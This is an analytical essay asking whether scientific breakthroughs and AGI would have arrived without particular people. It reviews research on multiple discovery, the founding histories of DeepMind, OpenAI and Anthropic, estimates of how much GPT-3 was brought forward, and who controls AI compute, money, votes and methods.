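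Clancy expects that the ideas most likely to be lost are those whose importance people recognise only in hindsight. Few people work on them, so if one gives up, it may be a long time before someone else makes the discovery. Potter doubts that this risk is large, because his list includes some inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence, because he didn't separate those inventions from the ones that everybody wanted. His list also can't include an idea that nobody has had yet.

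### When science split in two

Wars and borders have sometimes cut groups of scientists off from one another, which lets researchers check whether the groups make the same discoveries. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of one such case, the First World War. Scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. Before the war, an American paper's title was about as similar to the closest German and Austrian titles as to the closest American ones. The similarity between the two sides' titles then fell every year until the war ended, as their scientists drifted towards different questions.

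This is good evidence that scientists' choice of topics depends on whose work they can read. It is weaker evidence about whether someone else would have made a given discovery, since similar titles don't prove that two papers contain the same discovery, and scientists on each side may have changed topics because their governments had different needs.

The Cold War lasted much longer. The economists Borjas and Doran, whose work Clancy also reports, found that Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different subjects. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold, and American mathematicians did much less work in the areas they worked in than the size of the American profession would suggest. After the border opened, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20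 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

If Clancy's lower rates were right and the separation had been complete, most Soviet discoveries should have been new to Americans. Americans began to cite Soviet papers much more, but Borjas and Doran found little change in the total number of papers or in the citations they received, so the new knowledge doesn't seem to have transformed the subject. Either the most important results had already reached Americans, or Americans had found them independently. Clancy suggests it would help to take the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and count how many had an American equivalent.

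Cavendish's unpublished work is a smaller example of the same kind, and in some respects a cleaner one, because his secrecy kept his results from influencing the people who later repeated them. But historians find the case striking because others did repeat his results, and they would have no record of an unpublished discovery that nobody repeated and whose notes were thrown away.

### Is science inevitable?

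Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to replace hand-made lists with a search through more than 40 million journal articles. They used a measure called the disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a paper but stop citing the work it was based on:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

In the formula for D, Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. The sample contains 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. Papers that displaced the same earlier work count as multiple discoveries. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reformulated a result that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931.

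The number of breakthroughs that displaced the same work varied widely. If discoveries were rare, independent events, as in Merton's mathematical model, these numbers would follow a Poisson distribution, and large groups of co-discoverers would almost never occur. Li and colleagues found many more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce, and they found the same pattern in Merton's list and two other collections. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, though funding and collaboration affect how and when they happen.

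That conclusion goes further than the data. The search began with successful papers, so it can't show how many possible breakthroughs nobody made. Two papers can also displace the same work without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues show that a disruptive paper and the work it displaced share a field 62 percent of the time, against 1.5 percent by chance, but a field here can be as broad as molecular biology. Nor were all the discoveries independent. Li and colleagues describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. The large groups of co-discoverers also fit Clancy's picture at least as well as Merton's, because they suggest that many people are able to solve some problems and very few are able to solve others.

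*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index can also miss genuine twin discoveries. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/psi meson, and their papers cited each other. Anyone who later cited both therefore appeared to be citing a paper along with its references. One of the two papers scored −0.64, near the bottom, but would have scored 0.80, among the top 1 percent, without the citations between them.

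Kim and colleagues trained a model to find papers that later scientists used in similar ways. They checked 80 highly cited physics papers that the model had flagged as possible duplicate discoveries. In 34 cases, the authors acknowledged independent co-discoverers. Another 30 papers came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers. The method is a promising way to find duplicate discoveries, but these figures don't show how common they are in general, because the model selected papers that already looked like duplicates.

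Another limit of the disruption index is that it can give a breakthrough a low score. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, scores only 0.03 in Li and colleagues' list of breakthroughs that scientists had nominated. Their main count leaves out papers that score below 0.2, so it can't show whether anyone else would have found that design.

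### AGI in 2000 and now

Around 2000, AGI resembled the ideas that Clancy considers fragile. A few people thought it would be enormously important, but most experts considered it too distant to work on, so there were few attempts. The Singularity Institute's early plans called for as few as two programmers. Judging by the measured rates, if a group that small had found an essential idea and then abandoned it, decades might have passed before anyone else pursued it.

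By 2026, AGI was one of the most sought-after inventions in the world. A simple calculation shows how much the number of groups matters. Suppose each of n groups independently has a chance q of succeeding in any year. Then

average wait in years = 1 / (1 − (1 − q)^n).

If two groups each have a 1 percent chance a year of making the discovery, the average wait is about 50 years, and losing one group raises it to 100. With five groups and a 10 percent chance each, the wait is about 2.4 years, and losing one adds less than six months. The numbers are invented, and in reality new groups would join, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact values. One person's decision whether to build AGI could have changed the date by decades when hardly anyone was trying, but probably changes it much less now. The calculation also leaves out rivals who copy a method after someone else has shown that it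 works, which would make any one group even easier to replace.

The calculation assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for AI companies that buy the same chips and train their models in similar ways. If that approach stopped working, or a government cut off the supply of chips, all five might stall together. Having many groups also doesn't guarantee that a second one can finish. Potter found no second success or near-success in nearly a third of the cases where he found an independent effort. Most of the evidence comes from papers, proteins and inventions that small teams could afford, but few other groups could pay to develop a frontier AI model.

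Competition to make a discovery first may also lower the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that biologists finished the most promising protein structures more than two months faster than the least promising ones, but the results were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The gap in quality was smaller for publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that competition caused much of it. So if one AI company withdrew, others might well build AGI at nearly the same time but with less care. Biologists can replace a poor protein structure for about $120,000, and later teams have corrected most of the poor ones, but people might not be able to correct a badly designed superintelligence.

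## Whether the founders of the AI companies changed the course of events

Several of today's leading AI companies began before the race to build AGI became crowded, when one group's decision could still have mattered a great deal. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all started with the specific goal of developing it. The earliest founders announced that goal when few researchers took it seriously. They are probably the people, if anyone, who brought the singularity closer by choice and were hard to replace.

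### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy and video-game designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He told Fortune that nobody was talking about AI then and that the founders wanted to be the first company to build AGI. McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis described the business plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, which confused the investors who heard it.

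Hassabis recalled in *Demis Hassabis*, an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, that he and Legg extrapolated the growth of compute and the improvement of algorithms, and expected AGI to take about 20 years. They reasoned from trends, much as Kurzweil did, but they treated the forecast as a reason to start work.

DeepMind's founders found their first funding through people connected to the Singularity Institute. The Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it had raised $500,000 to $700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. It also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis spoke in 2010 on "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI" (DeepMind, 2019). Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, recounts that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them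 both to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he first talked to him about the tension between the bishop and the knight, and pitched the company the next day. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) puts Thiel's investment at about $2.25 million, nine times what he had given the Institute that year.

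Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Thiel got half the company for so little because Hassabis had "no plan B". Mallaby thought nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was more than ten years away. If so, Thiel was very hard to replace in 2010, but that soon changed. By late 2012, he had stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to a *Book review* of the same biography on LessWrong. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined the second and third rounds of funding and got about 1 percent of the company, according to his reply to the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Without Thiel, then, DeepMind might have started two or three years later.

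Google bought DeepMind, the first AGI company, for £400 million in 2014, four years after its founders had raised $2.25 million. Facebook had offered more, and Musk had also tried to buy it. The founders had concluded that they needed one of the richest companies in the world, and Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute, which Musk did not have.

### Altman's question to Musk

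On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, and said he thought many of the top 50 or so people would work on it. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

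The message became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Its wording is the same in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong compilation whose editor checked each email against its original source, and in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

Altman thought AI would arrive whatever any small group chose to do, but that a small group could determine who built it. A month later he proposed starting with seven to ten people and a governing board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and when it wasn't obvious how to do that, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk agreed to the whole proposal.

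Musk has said that OpenAI exists because his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. The two argued about it late into the night at a party, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds. But one commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* suspects that Musk would have found some other reason to start his own project, because people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind the year before fits this view.

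Elon Musk thought that announcing $100 million for OpenAI would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told his co-founders to announce $1 billion and said he would cover whatever nobody else provided. On the day of the announcement, in December 2015, Sam Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. Both companies evidently thought these researchers were hard to replace.

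Hassabis had hoped to gather the best AI developers in one team because he thought this gave the best chance of building AGI safely. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Musk attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans and then helped found a competitor. After that there were at least two teams, and each had to worry about the other.

### The bet on larger language models

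OpenAI's leaders bet on compute early but came to language rather late. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman, another founder, that the oldest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. He thought researchers would find the right algorithms once their computers could finish the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. He added that with enough funding, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born", which is close to what Vinge had said people could do.

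Sutskever expected the breakthrough to come from programs that compete against one another in simulated worlds. In January 2018 Brockman still described this as OpenAI's credible path, citing its success in the video game *Dota* and in DeepMind's Go program. Sutskever also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. In a December 2018 update to Musk, Altman began with a *Dota* tournament and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. He mentioned language only after these, saying he hoped OpenAI would produce short stories and a good dialogue bot the following year.

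OpenAI had by then published GPT-1, a program trained to predict the next word in a text. Alec Radford was the lead author, and Sutskever was one of his three co-authors. GPT-1 had about 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Dario Amodei, who led much of the company's research, was one of the strongest supporters of this growth. The people who made the decisive bet on larger models therefore overlapped only partly with the company's founders. Altman and Musk had created a place where researchers could make such a bet, but neither had planned this one in 2015.

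Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, or about $49 million including trials and earlier experiments (with a 90 percent range of $15 million to $130 million). The core team had 25 people. The project was large for OpenAI, which had about 100 employees in 2019, but small for Google. By one estimate, DeepMind alone spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding its computers.

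That estimate comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that compute would be necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. He shared Sutskever's faith in scale but doubted that OpenAI could pay for it. Rivals could copy any published idea almost at once and run it on more machines, so a poor company that published its research might be helping Google for free. Musk agreed. He left the board the next month, and in December he wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google, without dramatic change, was "0%. Not 1%," and that it needed billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget it."

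Musk was right that OpenAI would need billions, but it found another way to raise them. Emails published by OpenAI show that he had questioned its non-profit structure from the start. In March 2019 the company set up a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Altman was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment by then.

DeepMind had the money for scaling but did not believe in it. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as all brute force and no intelligence. The LessWrong reviewer thinks DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling around 2019.

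### What the rivals already had

Very little of what went into GPT-3 originated at OpenAI. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics chips, which persuaded much of the field that neural networks worked. All three GPT models use the transformer, which Google introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. That same year, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found that errors in translation, language modelling, and image and speech recognition fell along smooth, predictable curves as they trained models on more data. They had most of the evidence for a scaling law two years before OpenAI trained GPT-3.

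Google also had far more hardware. Sutskever guessed in 2017 that its Brain laboratory had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. Google had already used large amounts of compute on language. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* reports that Google's 2016 translation system took about 7 × 10²¹ calculations to train, some 350 times the trend for language models at the time (2 × 10¹⁹). In January 2020 Google announced a chatbot, Meena, that had taken more than a third as much compute to train as GPT-3.

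Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3. Rethink Priorities judged that they lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. The bet on GPT-3 therefore depended on what people believed, and rivals could adopt the same belief as soon as they saw the result.

DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put DeepMind 14 months behind. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so to outsiders it seemed 19 months behind.

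Other organisations took longer to replicate GPT-3 because they lacked compute and experienced engineers. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, tried on donated computers and failed. Meta completed the first deliberate replication, OPT-175B, and published it in May 2022. Its final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh as much as GPT-3's, largely because chips had improved.

In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues who had built GPT-3 left OpenAI to found a rival, Anthropic, saying they wanted to put more weight on safety. Anthropic was the third company in the sequence whose founders feared what would happen if somebody else built AGI first or built it badly. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI laboratory began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity.

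### Months for GPT-3

The argument that OpenAI brought large language models forward by only a few months is based on the fact that, by early 2020, rivals had the components needed to build them and at least one had begun doing so. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues there had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

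Cottier tried to measure how early GPT-3 was by asking when experts would have expected a model like it. He made three estimates, counted from its publication in May 2020. The average trend in training compute gave a date 25 months later. A line that allowed for unusually large models gave 2 months, and a researcher at another laboratory suggested about a year. He weighted them by how much he trusted each:

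(0.3 × 25) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 12) ≈ 11 months

His 90 percent range is 5 to 17 months, and he thinks it should probably be wider. The result depends heavily on the 25-month estimate, which he admits is probably too long because it describes an average system, while GPT-3 was one of the most expensive of its day. The other two estimates average about 5 months.

The date when experts expected a model is not quite the same as the date when a rival would have built it. Cottier separately estimates that if OpenAI had not published, it would have taken anyone else another six months (range 1 to 18) to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. He also guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both DeepMind and Google by six months, with the same range. A six-month delay would have moved DeepMind's completion of Gopher to June 2021, 13 months after OpenAI's paper,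 and the full range gives 8 to 25 months. DeepMind could have matched GPT-3 somewhat before surpassing it with Gopher, so these figures may be a little high. But even the estimates that favour a gap of months allow for a year or two.

A senior member of OpenAI's staff said the company held back the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about AGI, and added that "it's months, it doesn't really count." Cottier puts the delay at about four months.

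### Years for the companies themselves

Supposing that OpenAI had not built GPT-3 in 2020 is very different from supposing that OpenAI had not been founded in 2015. By 2020 OpenAI had been demonstrating larger and larger language models for two years, and GPT-2 was well known in the field. Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Google's Meena also came after GPT-2. The DeepMind and Google projects show that others could have produced something like GPT-3 at about the same time, but they don't show that anyone would have done so if OpenAI had never existed.

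The LessWrong *Book review* reports that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT, its popular chatbot of late 2022, after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product it had already made. Anthropic could therefore have launched such a chatbot within months, but its early models are also weak evidence that chatbots like ChatGPT would have appeared without OpenAI, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

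The case that the founders sped up AI by years also depends on how the companies provoked one another. Without Thiel's money there might have been no DeepMind for Google to buy in 2014, and without that purchase Altman and Musk would have had less reason to found OpenAI. OpenAI then trained the researchers who founded Anthropic, and ChatGPT brought Google fully into the race. Hassabis told Mallaby at the time that it was war. If each step made the next happen sooner, small accelerations could have added up to several years.

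However, without OpenAI, Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, where he would have had access to far more hardware. He might have persuaded Google to train a very large model before 2020, but in 2017 he believed that DeepMind gave its researchers only 50 GPUs each for exploring questions, and its leaders looked down on brute force. The emails don't show whether he would have succeeded. Google's internal records might help, if they show whether anyone there asked for the compute to train a model of GPT-3's size before May 2020 and what answer they got.

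Removing OpenAI might have delayed such models by a few years, but probably not by decades, because training costs were falling. Once Meta could train a comparable model for under $2 million, a great many companies could afford to try, and the idea did not take a genius to think of. Some of the saving came from published methods and software, which might have arrived later without OpenAI, but most came from better chips, so Dafoe's point about cheap compute applies well here.

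An earlier GPT-3 also may not bring the singularity forward by the same amount. If the supply of chips or electricity later limits progress, developers who had their methods two years sooner may just wait longer for hardware. But if it takes early success to persuade investors to pay for the chips and power stations, the singularity may come two years sooner, or even more. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in accelerating similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software, which favours the second possibility.

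### Who leads, and how openly

The founders mostly argued about who should lead. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure he was negotiating would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they did not want to prevent a dictatorship by DeepMind only to make one possible at OpenAI. Musk ended the talks the same day.

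There is much better evidence that the founders changed who built the first models like GPT-3, and when the public learned of them, than that they changed the date these models arrived by years. In 2014 Google owned both Google Brain and DeepMind. Without OpenAI, the first such models would most likely have come from one of these laboratories, and Google would have decided when to disclose them. DeepMind waited a year to announce its language model Gopher. OpenAI published GPT-3 within about seven months of training it, then let outside developers use it through an online service. Interest rose sharply only when those developers began posting examples of what it could do.

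OpenAI was less open than its name suggests, and its founders had planned for that. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters, and outsiders got access to comparable models in 2022 from Meta and a research group called BigScience. So OpenAI told the public about powerful language models earlier than Google probably would have, but without giving the models away.

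Competition also made companies less careful about how they released their models. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled." He leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, partly because of the rivalry between the United States and China. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, because Mallaby mostly describes Altman and Musk starting a race for reasons unrelated to China. The emails mostly support the reviewer. Musk did forward a news report about China's plans to lead in AI in July 2017, but OpenAI was a year and a half old by then, and in 2015 its founders had been worried about Google.

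In May 2015, Altman argued that since nobody could stop AI, the only useful choice was who would build it. He was roughly right about his own influence if OpenAI changed who led the field and moved the date of AGI by a few months. But if OpenAI and the companies it provoked brought AGI forward by years, he had more influence over the date than he assumed, and he would have needed a reason to think the world was better off having AGI sooner.

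## How few people and companies AI progress depends on

In 2015 Altman wrote about the top 50 or so people in AI as if everyone knew who they were. As of late 2026, companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, but the number of people who make the key decisions may not have grown much. The group looks larger or smaller depending on whether one counts compute, money, shareholders' votes, researchers or ideas.

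### Who uses the compute and who owns it

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025. The estimates are in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip for training and running AI models.

| Developer | Best estimate (millions of H100s) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
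| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together the five had about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million were working worldwide if new chips take three months to install, so the five had a little under 40 percent. If installation takes six months, the total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half. Other companies probably use the rest to recommend posts and adverts, run open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), and do research in fields such as biology and robotics.

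A newcomer with enough money can therefore find compute that no frontier company is using. It can also rent compute from a rival, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one. If a frontier company dropped out, its chips would still work, and its competitors would be the obvious customers.

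This slack may not last, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI calculates that if the two started with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. Anthropic's main providers include Google, which also competes with it.

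### Who pays

The same few companies supply most of the money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their forecasts of capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 to $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion at Meta. The total is $720 to $740 billion, though not all of it goes to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the year's total for five technology companies at up to $828 billion.

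Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that this spending would pass $1 trillion in 2027 if the trend held, which it may not. Once the leading developers are using nearly all the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI estimates that quadrupling it every year would then require companies to more than double their capital spending annually. The world could afford that growth from a base of $1 trillion only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

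A handful of chief executives approve the budgets, but they depend on a much larger number of investors and customers who could change their minds. Some companies are better protected against this than others. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But it has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, so its cash would not last long if its revenue stopped growing.

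### Who holds the votes

Eleven people hold the deciding votes at Anthropic, and public shareholders can be outvoted on everything. Those deciding votes are split between two groups, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

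The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees as Neil Shah (a health-charity executive), Richard Fontaine (the head of a national security think tank), Ben Bernanke (the former Federal Reserve chairman) and Christopher Stubbs (a physicist). If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so controlling it takes four of the seven founders. The founders lose this share once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google, which supply much of the company's compute, hold mainly non-voting shares.

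Eleven is a slight undercount, because employees will vote on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not designed around AI safety.

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has the highest authority at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the Foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can stop the company from releasing a model. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, but others can also dismiss them. A committee of the Foundation's board, chaired by Zico Kolter, oversees safety throughout the company. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to its board and to this committee, though he is a non-voting observer on the company's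 board.

A veto over releases would still let OpenAI train a model, learn from it and use it for research without selling it, unless the Foundation treated those steps as safety decisions too.

### Where better methods come from

If good ideas could take the place of compute, all this spending would give the largest companies less of an advantage. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas had made language models more efficient. They started from an estimate by other researchers that better methods had cut the calculations needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The compute that developers used had meanwhile grown about ten-million-fold, or seven powers of ten. If every tenfold gain counts equally, the split is

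share due to compute = 7 / (7 + log₁₀ 22,000) = 7 / 11.3 ≈ 62 percent,

which leaves 38 percent for methods.

To see where the 22,000 came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that the transformer replaced, which is less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

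They then trained models of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. They calculated that the benefit of a second innovation, DeepMind's correction to earlier advice from OpenAI, also grows with compute. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, and in 2022 DeepMind showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. At the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer, 3.7 to DeepMind's correction and 2.6 to everything else they counted. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88 percent of the gain they could explain.

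So a few innovations do seem to account for most of it, though with large reservations. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 is extrapolated to models trained with far more compute. The total is about 3,360, and the researchers set out to explain 22,000, which is about 6.5 times as much. The study also stops in 2023. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model work through a problem at length before it answers, though more compute for the initial training still helps.

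Eight people wrote the transformer paper and 22 wrote DeepMind's, and all thirty worked for Google or its subsidiary. This very small group produced most of a decade's measured gains in method. But they published both ideas, so every competitor could use them without needing those thirty people.

The ideas helped developers with large computers much more than those with small ones. At a budget of 10¹⁶ calculations, which is tiny by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues find that a decade of better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give over ten years. They point out that a developer may not recognise an important method without a large computer to try it on. That weakens Dafoe's argument that any doctoral student can run the decisive experiment once compute is cheap. A student who compared the transformer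 with its predecessor on a small machine would have seen a useful improvement, but one far smaller than a factor of 352.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this dependence. If C is a model's ability, A the quality of the methods and T the training compute, the relation is in effect

C = min(A, T).

When A is already as large as T, even a brilliant new method adds nothing until someone buys more chips. The real limit is less strict, but either way a researcher with an idea needs the backing of someone with a data centre.

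Companies act as if some researchers are hard to replace. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025 and hand-delivered soup to some of them. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT the year after Amodei and his colleagues left, so losing them can't have held it back for long.

### How long rivals take to catch up

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and OpenAI did not explain in detail how it had trained o1-preview. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the open-weight reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts the gap between the two releases at 130 days.

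Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between its release and the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it was released on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model. The gap had grown to 93 days by then, because it grows every day until someone releases a better model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

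Other measures give longer delays:

- Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index of ability.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, judging by how long a task models can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at hacking and computer security.
- *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those whose questions are secret.

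The last comparison suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than on new problems. All these figures also leave out the leading companies' unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger.

It is hard to tell whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. Mozilla finds that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, so earlier hopes that open models would catch up may have been premature. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that whether they do will depend more on economics than on ability, since somebody has to keep paying for models that anyone can download.

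Only a dozen or so people run the leading AI companies, but these delays are short enough that any one chief executive probably couldn't postpone the singularity by much. If the company with the best model closed tomorrow, at least one other organisation would probably have an equally good model within three or four months, and competitors could hire the closed company's staff and rent the chips it had been using.

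Removing all of the leaders would be different, because a follower's delay measures how long it takes to copy. DeepSeek knew that a reasoning model was possible and had seen how well one performed. Suppose the leaders would have needed T months to reach some milestone, the best follower is L months behind, and without anyone to copy it advances at a fraction s of their speed. Then

delay = (T + L) / s − T.

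If the leaders stop 24 months short of the milestone (T) and the follower is three months behind them (L), a follower that keeps up their pace reaches the milestone only three months later than they would have. At half their pace, it gets there 30 months later. The measured lags give us L, but nobody has measured the follower's relative speed (s), which would depend heavily on who bought the compute that the leaders had been using.

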